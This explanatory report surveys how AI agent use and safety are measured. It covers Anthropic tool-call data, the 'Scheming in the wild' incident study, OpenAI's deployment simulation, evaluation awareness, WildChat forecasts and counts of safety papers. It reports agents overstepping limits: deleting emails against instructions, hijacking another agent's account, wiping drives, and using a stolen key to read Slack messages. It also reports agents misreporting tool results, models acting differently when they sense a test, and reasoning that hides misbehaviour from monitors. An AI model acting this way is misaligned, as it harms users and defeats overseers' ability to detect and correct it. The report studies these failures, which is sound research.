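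Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of API tool calls for the simplest tasks, compared with 67% for the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

### Risky and irreversible actions

To estimate the risks, Anthropic had Claude judge a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

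The 0.8% is a share of actions, and a single task can involve many actions. If every action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action. In practice, irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain tasks, with an email agent taking many and a programming agent few. The share of tasks with an irreversible action could still be far above 0.8%, but Anthropic can't calculate it without linking the tool calls from each task. Most irreversible actions, such as sending an ordinary email, do no damage.

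Claude also scored each action's risk from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores within groups of similar actions. The riskiest group, at 6.0, involved hiding code inside ordinary-looking software to steal access keys. Anthropic thinks many of these cases were security tests. Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8 and retrieving patients' medical records 4.4.

These averages describe typical actions better than rare disasters. One disastrous command among thousands of routine ones would barely change its group's score, and Anthropic leaves out groups with too few actions or customers.

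### How fast agentic use is growing

More recent figures suggest that agents have spread quickly. Anthropic's economic research, which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of a coding agent has more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, but that number is hard to interpret because people can do something else while an agent works.

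The hardware to run agents is growing too. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The estimate combines chip sales with an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips (Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026).

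This growth is in capacity, so agentic use itself could have grown more slowly if chips sat idle, or faster if companies moved them from chat to agents. Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. If even a small part of that happens, counts of agentic use from early 2026 will be a poor guide for researchers who want to study problems before they become common.

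### Access for outside researchers

Nearly all the figures on agents come from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers is a partial exception. A Stanford lab, an Oxford lab and METR designed their own studies, and each received results from about 250,000 conversations in April and May.

Only METR's study covers agents. It uses Claude Code conversations from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, so it leaves out corporate customers. METR's early results suggest that newer models save people more time. METR bases its figures for time saved on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI. These estimates correlated with real completion times from an earlier study of developers, but that isn't enough to validate the savings, because estimates that were always double the real times would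 correlate perfectly with them and still greatly exaggerate the benefit.

Under the agreements, Anthropic could review the three groups' work for user privacy, confidential company information, accuracy and anything that might help people break its rules. It couldn't block a result for being embarrassing. Anthropic says it asked the groups to correct some of their descriptions of its analysis tool.

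Anthropic's staff also read every open-ended category before sharing it, and removed or edited some, mainly those that described how users got around its safeguards. These changes affected 4.28% of conversations in the Stanford data and 2.96% in METR's. They should have little effect on most research questions, but anyone studying jailbreaks would lose some of the most useful evidence.

The researchers were more independent than Anthropic's employees but less independent than people with their own data. Anthropic chose groups it already knew, paid for the analysis and decided what to share. It has published the totals each group received, so other researchers can check the conclusions. METR's totals are therefore a public source on agentic use, though they contain no transcripts.

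Full records of coding agents would be hard to publish safely, since they can contain private code and passwords. Even summaries can reveal some information. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed, but they linked one category to a popular open-source project because the category's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software.

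### Consequential tasks and human control

The Stanford study is much broader but covers only ordinary chats. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from Claude's website and excluded Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's other agentic product. An LLM judge rated each task by how hard its outcome would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage a mistake could do:

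| Level | Example | Share of conversations with a task | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Personal notes | 20% | 13% |
| Operational | A draft presentation for a team | 24% | 16% |
| Consequential | A delicate email to a client | 44% | 29% |
| High-stakes | A contract with legal liability | 12% | 8% |

The last column includes in its total the 34% of conversations that had no task to rate. Consequential and high-stakes tasks therefore appeared in about 37% of all conversations, not the "over half" in Anthropic's summary. "Consequential" is a broad label that can include any client email that needs careful wording. The high-stakes group is closer to what most people would call serious, and it made up about 24% of tasks in legal and financial guidance.

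The person led the work in 72% of conversations, and Claude worked with little or no human input in 18%. That 18% share rose to 59% for making presentations and fell to 5% for personal medical guidance. People used Claude's output unchanged in 21% of ephemeral tasks but only 13% of high-stakes ones, so they seem to take more care when the stakes are higher.

Part of this control comes from the product, since a person in a chat has to write every message and decide what to do with each reply. The 72% figure therefore can't be applied to Claude Code, where an agent can take many actions between messages and experienced users often approve them all automatically.

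The labels are also less certain than the sample size suggests. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten WildChat conversations, where the judge was right 56% of the time at first. They then rewrote the questions until the judge got all of those conversations right. Because they revised the questions to fit these conversations, that result is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on others. Even ten correct answers on new conversations would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 26%.

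### Incidents that users posted

Users sometimes publish reports of agents misbehaving. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for such reports. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer didn't intend, but also counted behaviour with only one of these features, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

Researchers collected 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI along with a problem or a shocked reaction, and contained an image or a link to a chat. They used one language model to cut these to 183,420 and Claude Opus 4.6 to score the remaining posts from 0 to 9. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents with a score of 5 or more.

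In one incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Another agent lost access to the chat service Discord and took over a second agent's account to keep posting. In the highest-scoring incident, with 8 points, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

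These reports are good evidence that such behaviour happens outside laboratory tests, at least where someone has investigated the case, as with matplotlib. The total is less reliable. Nearly three-quarters of the incidents got the lowest qualifying score, and fewer than one in 200 of the posts that Opus scored qualified at all. If Opus had wrongly given a qualifying score to 0.3% of posts, it would have produced about 550 false reports. The researchers compared its scores with human ones on only 52 posts, too few to rule out an error rate that low.

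The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so growing talk about misbehaving AI doesn't fully explain the increase. Growing use of agents might explain it. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and the popular agent framework OpenClaw appeared during the study. If agentic use also grew 4.9-fold, the risk per session stayed the same.

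Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they lack this denominator, and that many incidents never reach X because companies keep their work confidential or users don't notice them. AI developers could supply the denominator for some behaviours. For example, Anthropic could calculate the percentage of times that Claude Code keeps working after a user tells it to stop.

It is also hard to tell scheming from incompetence. Claude Code ran a command that destroyed a live system holding two and a half years of students' work, and Google's Antigravity agent wiped a user's whole drive when asked to clear a cache. The researchers say that misunderstood instructions could explain many of the worst cases. Training models to follow instructions more accurately might prevent those, but it wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from ignoring an instruction it understands and hiding that it did so.

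## Replaying old conversations to predict a new model's failures

Developers can use old logs to help predict how a new model will behave before they release it. They take a real conversation, delete the old model's last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. Anthropic did this with conversations in which Claude had been sycophantic, and *DelusionEval* did it with the chat histories of harmed users. Both used conversations that had gone wrong, so neither could estimate how often a new model would fail in ordinary use. To estimate that rate, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replayed random ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They call the method deployment simulation.

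### How the simulation works

Suppose ChatGPT runs on GPT-5.2 and OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4. The simulation has five steps:

1. OpenAI removes identifying details from recent GPT-5.2 conversations and picks user messages at random. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
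4. An LLM judge checks every reply against a fixed list of failures. The share it flags is the forecast for GPT-5.4.
5. After the release, the same judge checks GPT-5.4's real replies, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

The list has 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involve either replies to vulnerable users, such as encouraging harmful dependence on the chatbot, or content that OpenAI forbids. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a search. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026. It excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

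### The calculator-hacking error

All these failures are rare, so a forecast can be within a tiny fraction of a percentage point of the true rate and still be badly wrong. Williams and colleagues therefore use a symmetric multiplicative error, which is the larger of two ratios:

error = max(forecast ÷ observed rate, observed rate ÷ forecast)

A perfect forecast has an error of 1, and a forecast of either twice or half the true rate has an error of 2. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers calculate each rate as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1), where *K* is the number of failures and *N* the number of replies.

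The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as though it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a steep fall, but the rate more than tripled. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of 3.2.

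These are some of the other GPT-5.4 forecasts, with rates per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of forecast | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Forbidden sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
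| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Stating "facts" the model doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The calculator-hacking error is unlikely to be due to chance. If OpenAI replayed all of the roughly 200,000 conversations it had sampled from GPT-5.2, the forecast was based on about three cases, whereas the true rate would have produced about 70.

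To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The users' messages then came from the right period, so any remaining error had to come mainly from the simulation itself. The simulation was the main source of the largest errors. Without its contribution, the worst error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they had run the model through different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they say they have since fixed. However, OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report published with a model) still reports a median error of 1.5 when GPT-5.5 replays its own conversations.

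### Does it beat simpler forecasts?

Across 60 forecasts, covering three models and 20 kinds of failure, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Almost any sensible forecast would correlate well, because some failures are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

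Williams and colleagues preregistered a prediction that the simulation would forecast failures better than last time's rates. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of failures. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). A few common failures dominate this average. The simulation's large gain on invented tool results roughly cancelled its loss on doubtful "facts", and with calculator hacking excluded, the two methods would have nearly tied.

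The researchers point out that the simulation did better where it mattered most. It was more accurate than last time's rates in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be off by at least a factor of 1.5 in those 11. A developer also doesn't know before the release which rates will change.

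A more useful measure is how often a predicted change comes true. In eight categories, the GPT-5.4 forecast differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them and in the opposite direction in three: harassment, doubtful "facts" and calculator hacking. OpenAI can avoid some of these mistakes by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, since errors that affect both should partly cancel out.

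The simulation has a clearer advantage over OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Those tests aren't meant to measure how common a failure is. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of their harassment prompts, over 300 times its failure rate in real use. A developer might still hope that a model that does worse on these prompts will also do worse after release.

When the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the hard prompts. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model got a perfect score on them, so they could not predict any change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. Across all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation was right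 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

The hard prompts worked poorly for extremism because the test had become too easy. Replaying ordinary conversations avoids this weakness, but with so few comparisons, the evidence that the simulation is better is still modest.

### Blind forecasts and later checks

Forecasts are better evidence when researchers make them before seeing the results, because they can't adjust the method until it fits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), released with the model in March, contained a first set of forecasts. The researchers then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before anyone on the team had seen the real rates. The study's main results use this second set. The forecasts were therefore blind, but the researchers didn't make all of them before the release.

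After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes in its comparison figures. One had made the hard prompts look less predictive than they were, and the other had done the same to last time's rates. Correcting them weakened the case for the simulation. The p-value for its advantage over the hard prompts in predicting exact rates rose from 0.006 to 0.047, and the researchers no longer treat that result as confirmed. They published the corrections, which makes the rest of the study easier to trust.

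Later releases have added less evidence than they could have. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases". When GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI said it couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because the simulation had changed too much. A company that keeps improving its forecasting method will continue to have this problem unless it also runs the old version.

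### Finding failures nobody has listed

A test with a fixed list of failures can't find one that isn't on the list, so the audit in step three could be more valuable than the forecasts. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI learned about it only after the release. When the researchers later simulated that release, the audit found the behaviour. They know of no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the audit has succeeded in the only case available, and that case was a fairly common failure they already knew about.

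For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The researchers conclude that any kind it missed occurred in at most about 0.003% of replies. This assumes the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, and a single known example isn't enough to establish that.

The audit and the forecasts can also fail at the same time. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking when it simulated GPT-5.6, which is encouraging, but an earlier version of the simulation had missed about 95% of the calculator hacking in GPT-5.4.

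### Evaluation awareness

Replaying real conversations may also help with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. OpenAI researchers write in a post on how models reason about oversight that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Marius Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a training run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% early on to 20.6% later.

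Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, using GPT-5.2. First, they gave a separate copy of the model a finished conversation and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 had written before replying, both for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it:

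| Measure | Traditional tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the conversation a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% of alignment tests | 0.018% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 62–76% of alignment tests | 0.12% |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the detector labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real ones. On all three measures, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

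The detector's near-perfect score on traditional tests is less alarming than it looks, because the detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, and some of the tests were mathematics competitions that no one had tried to disguise. The score also reflects what the model could recognise when asked, not what it was thinking when it replied. The reasoning measures are more relevant to safety, because they show that GPT-5.2 often thought about its graders during tests of its honesty and obedience. But they can miss a model that recognises a test without writing that down.

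The comparison still strongly supports using real conversations. A user who asks for help with a landlord, misspells half the words and changes the subject twice is hard to imitate. Real conversations do sometimes look like tests, though, and the detector's false alarms mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for homework help.

### Simulating agents

An agent's work is much harder to replay than a conversation. Suppose GPT-5.4 opened a file, ran a test and then searched a company's messages. A new model might open a different file, so its next step would depend on something the old record doesn't contain. Letting the new model act on the real systems would be dangerous, because the failures OpenAI wants to predict could happen during the replay.

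Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the results of the agent's actions. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given Codex, the company's coding agent. At first, a judge shown a real ending and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code as it had stood at the time, examples of real tool results and read-only access to some online services. After that, the judge made the same mistake 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had been guessing.

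Later simulations were somewhat less convincing, fooling the judge about 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-5.6 simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.5 had shown, such as deleting data without asking. OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. This match is the best sign so far that the method can work for agents, though OpenAI published little detail about it.

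OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts, 53% fewer than the 73 flagged for GPT-5.6. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

Evaluation awareness makes this result harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 and 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come only from tasks where Astra showed visible signs of evaluation awareness.

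A reply to the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests one possible cause of this awareness. Models may mention tests when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, both in real use and in simulations. If so, a simulator's mistakes could easily reveal to the model that it is in a simulation.

Astra seems to recognise hand-built tests much more often. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in those tests was not substantial evidence about its alignment. The tasks differ too much to compare these rates directly with the 9.6% for replayed work, but replaying real work does leave a much larger share of cases in which the model shows no sign of suspicion.

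A second problem is that the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 to write down incriminating thoughts, so flags may have fallen partly because the monitor misses more misbehaviour. This matters more for subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing a task badly, than for obvious acts such as deleting data, which a monitor can detect without the reasoning.

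### WildChat as a stand-in for private traffic

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, which is public. OpenAI tested whether doing so would produce useful forecasts. There was good reason to doubt it would, because WildChat's users were unusual, its conversations were two to three years old, and about two-thirds of those in OpenAI's sample had no more than two user messages. About 3% of the sample contained only a greeting.

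Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. If a failure actually occurs ten times in 100,000 replies, an error of 2.44 means a forecast of about four or 24. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better, when guessing would be right half the time.

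A companion post, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, covers the same three models plus GPT-5 and the older o3. With the larger set, the errors are bigger. For example, the two analyses measured how much worse the forecasts of misaligned behaviour became when the judge couldn't see the model's private reasoning, as outsiders usually can't:

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
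|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 |
| Average error, judge sees the reasoning | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Average error, judge doesn't see it | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Losing the reasoning made only a modest difference on average, but Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. This is presumably because a judge given only a confident answer can't tell whether the model was uncertain.

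WildChat's forecasts also reflected differences between the models. In the replays, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its real rate, although nothing like it appeared in the original conversations. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models on each kind of failure, and the WildChat rankings had an average correlation of 0.57 with the real ones. That is useful for finding large differences between models but not for deciding between two similar ones.

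The forecasts were worst for six kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Since no error can be below 1, the errors for these six would have to average at least 37. That is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6, which covers eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including these six. The two averages were probably calculated differently, and a few rates close to zero could have inflated the larger one. It is safer to conclude that WildChat forecasts these failures much less accurately than the rest, without assuming that the forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of 37.

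This test measured failures in ChatGPT, where agentic use is much rarer than in Codex. Forecasts from WildChat might be even worse for a coding agent, but nobody has published a test of this.

WildChat may be more valuable to outsiders than the comparison with private data suggests. OpenAI already knows the last model's failure rates, which predict a new model's failures about as well as its simulation does. Outsiders rarely have those rates, particularly for other companies' models, so even a forecast that is off by a factor of two or three could tell them something new. But the original chatbots in WildChat were OpenAI's, and the forecasts could be less accurate for other companies' models. Those companies could check by running the same comparison on their own traffic.

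### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a list of failures to look for. They compared the results with scores that Leike (2026) had published in *Alignment is not solved*, which came from Petri, an automated testing tool from Anthropic.

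Petri tests a model in invented scenarios instead of replaying old conversations. A language model acts as an investigator, sets up a scenario such as a threatened shutdown, and spends several turns trying to get the tested model to misbehave. Another model then scores the conversation. Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, called this "very imperfect" but the best overall measure of alignment available at the time.

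Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, and the two rankings were almost identical. Their Spearman correlation was 0.97, calculated as

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The rankings disagreed on only two of the 55 possible pairs. Together with the correlation, this means that one model was two places away from its position in the other ranking, two others were one place away, and the remaining eight matched exactly.

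Models rank in the same order on short, mostly harmless requests from 2023 and 2024 as they do on invented emergencies, which is surprising. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Models that behave better in ordinary conversations may also behave better when the stakes are high, in which case WildChat would be an easy way to learn about both. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failures, such as making things up or agreeing to too much, even though its scenarios are about deception and sabotage. In that case, the agreement would be weak evidence about high-stakes behaviour.

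Newer models did better on both measures, which could also explain much of the agreement. Ordering the models by release date might agree fairly well with either ranking. A better test would compare models released at about the same time and use only Petri's scores for serious misbehaviour. Some of the matching is also uncertain, because Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the names of unlabelled models in Leike's chart from their release dates.

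### OpenAI as its own judge

An OpenAI model judged all 15 models, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's own. They repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge and got almost the same order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so both judges may share that bias. A judge from another company would be a better check.

A related weakness is that OpenAI uses the same judge before and after a release, so an accurate forecast shows only that the judge flagged about the same share of replies both times. If the judge missed half of all deceptive replies each time, the forecast would still look accurate, but the true rate would be twice the forecast. Having people check the judge's decisions would help.

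The method also tests only one reply at a time, in a conversation where an older model wrote the earlier replies. It therefore can't capture how a new model might gradually encourage dependence over several weeks. The GPT-5.4 forecast for emotional reliance was a third of the observed rate, though the study doesn't show whether this limitation explains the gap. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts overall.

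### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT received 2.6 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so a failure at that rate would happen about 13,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

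Replaying more conversations helps but quickly becomes expensive. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and then adjusting the failure counts to match. For example, if researchers replay conversations about poisons at 100 times their natural frequency, they can count each failure in them as a hundredth of a case. This works only if they can guess which conversations are risky. Replaying also can't reveal failures that depend on a new ability, such as controlling a user's bank account, if no one could have asked the old model to use it. To find those failures, OpenAI still relies on people and programs that deliberately try to make the model fail.

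## Counts of what safety research studies

Comparing what people do with chatbots to what safety researchers study also requires counting the research. *The Shifted and the Overlooked* (Ouyang et al., 2023) is an early comparison of this kind, though of language-model research in general rather than safety in particular. It sorts real requests to GPT models by task and compares them with the tasks in standard research benchmarks. Users often wanted help with tasks such as design and planning, which the benchmarks mostly left out or treated differently.

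Ouyang and colleagues could match logs to benchmarks because a task such as planning can appear in both. Safety research is harder to match to logs because researchers mostly organise it by method or type of failure. A user's question about whether her landlord is cheating her would go under housing or legal advice in a log, but the research that affects the answer might be a paper about human feedback that never mentions landlords.

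### Safety papers from five companies and six universities

In *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) started with 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington.

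To find the safety research, the researchers kept papers with at least one of about two dozen words, such as "bias", "testing" or "oversight", in the title or abstract. This roughly halved the collection. A language model then rejected most of the remaining papers as not really about safety or reliability, which left 1,178, or 12.5% of the original collection. A model then read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of eight categories.

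Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues gave each institution credit in proportion to its share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. After this adjustment, 255 of the companies' 1,527 papers (17%) are about safety and reliability, compared with 438 of the universities' 3,578 (12%).

Google DeepMind accounts for 969 of the 1,527 company papers, so the combined figures mostly reflect its research. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 126. A change in what either of them studies would hardly affect the combined figures, even though most of the evidence from company logs comes from their chatbots.

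Testing and evaluation is the largest category among the companies' safety papers, followed by alignment, privacy and security, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and ethics and bias. The three smallest are the risks of products already in use, policy and governance, and the safety of agents. Strauss and colleagues chart these results without numbers for the small categories, so exact shares are available for only some of the eight. They also report that the companies' work on testing and alignment grew especially fast after 2022, while their attention to bias declined.

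The ranking by citations is less reliable because the dataset seems to lack OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would almost certainly have put alignment first.

### What the 4% figure measures

The study's best-known result is that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers address high-stakes uses and risks of AI products. Strauss and colleagues found these papers with a separate keyword search, whose results they also adjusted for authorship:

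| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Accuracy, including made-up answers | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Sycophancy, persuasion and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 7 | 85% |
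| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

The 4% is 67 of the companies' 1,527 generative AI papers, and the 6% is 217 of the universities' 3,578. (The rows add up to slightly more, perhaps because some papers cover two topics.) The totals include papers on subjects such as making models faster, so the percentages aren't shares of safety research.

In its own summary, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project mistakenly says that 96% of companies' "safety" outputs stop at pre-release concerns. The 96% is everything outside the 67 papers, and most of that isn't safety research.

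The table's last column allows a rough correction. If the safety shares are the same for companies and universities, these topics account for about 12% of the companies' safety papers and 19% of the universities'. Both percentages are still small, but about three times the published figures.

The companies' overall share is lower than the universities' mainly because they published less on medicine, misinformation and finance. Relative to their total output, they published about twice as much as the universities on accuracy. The two groups were almost level on sycophancy, persuasion and similar behaviour, which made up about 0.4% of each group's papers.

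The keywords limit what these counts can show. The search for finance would match papers on models built to analyse company reports, which explains why so few of the finance papers are about safety. The behavioural keywords include "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasion", but also "reward hacking", in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it. They don't include loneliness, companionship or emotional dependence.

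Strauss and colleagues report that none of the 22 behavioural papers covers addiction or relationships with chatbots. This is good evidence that these institutions published very little research on those topics, because papers in an active field would probably have included at least one of the search keywords. It doesn't prove that no such research existed, since the search could easily have missed a study of Replika users.

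The data also ends in March 2025, a month before OpenAI released and then withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), covers the same period. The finding is therefore a baseline from before that episode and doesn't describe current research.

### Eighty company papers from 2022 to 2024

An earlier count looked only at companies. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They read the titles and abstracts themselves and put each paper in the area that fitted best:

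| Area | Papers | Share of the 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Making models forget dangerous skills | 2 | 3% |
| Models made to misbehave so that researchers can study them | 1 | 1% |
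| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

These are shares of safety papers, so they can't be compared directly with the 4% and 6%. The category closest to sycophancy is honesty, which covers chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. It has only three papers, though some work on human feedback may also deal with sycophancy.

Strauss and colleagues write that their results broadly confirm the earlier count by Delaney and colleagues. Both counts show that companies concentrate on how models behave before release. But Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out research on reducing the risks of systems already in use, so their count can't show whether companies neglected it.

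Delaney and colleagues also asked which areas companies have a business reason to research. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and made chatbots much more useful, so its first place in the counts is unsurprising. They expected companies to do little more work on interacting AI systems, designs that are safe from the start, and models made to misbehave for study. They worried that these areas might progress slowly without money from governments or charities.

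The zeros in the table come from an old count. OpenAI has since simulated tens of thousands of coding tasks to look for misbehaving agents, and Anthropic has measured how long its agents work unattended. Neither study clearly belongs under interacting systems or control, but both would add to the amount of agent research in a new count.

### Newer counts of papers and people

Safety research has grown quickly, though more slowly than research on generative AI as a whole. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers overlook addiction and the loss of skills, counts papers at the leading machine-learning and language-technology conferences. Safety papers rose from about 600 in 2022 (9% of all papers) to over 2,000 in 2025 (about 12%), while papers on generative AI rose from about 900 to about 9,000. The most common safety subject was "information hazards", meaning harm from the information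 a model reveals or provides.

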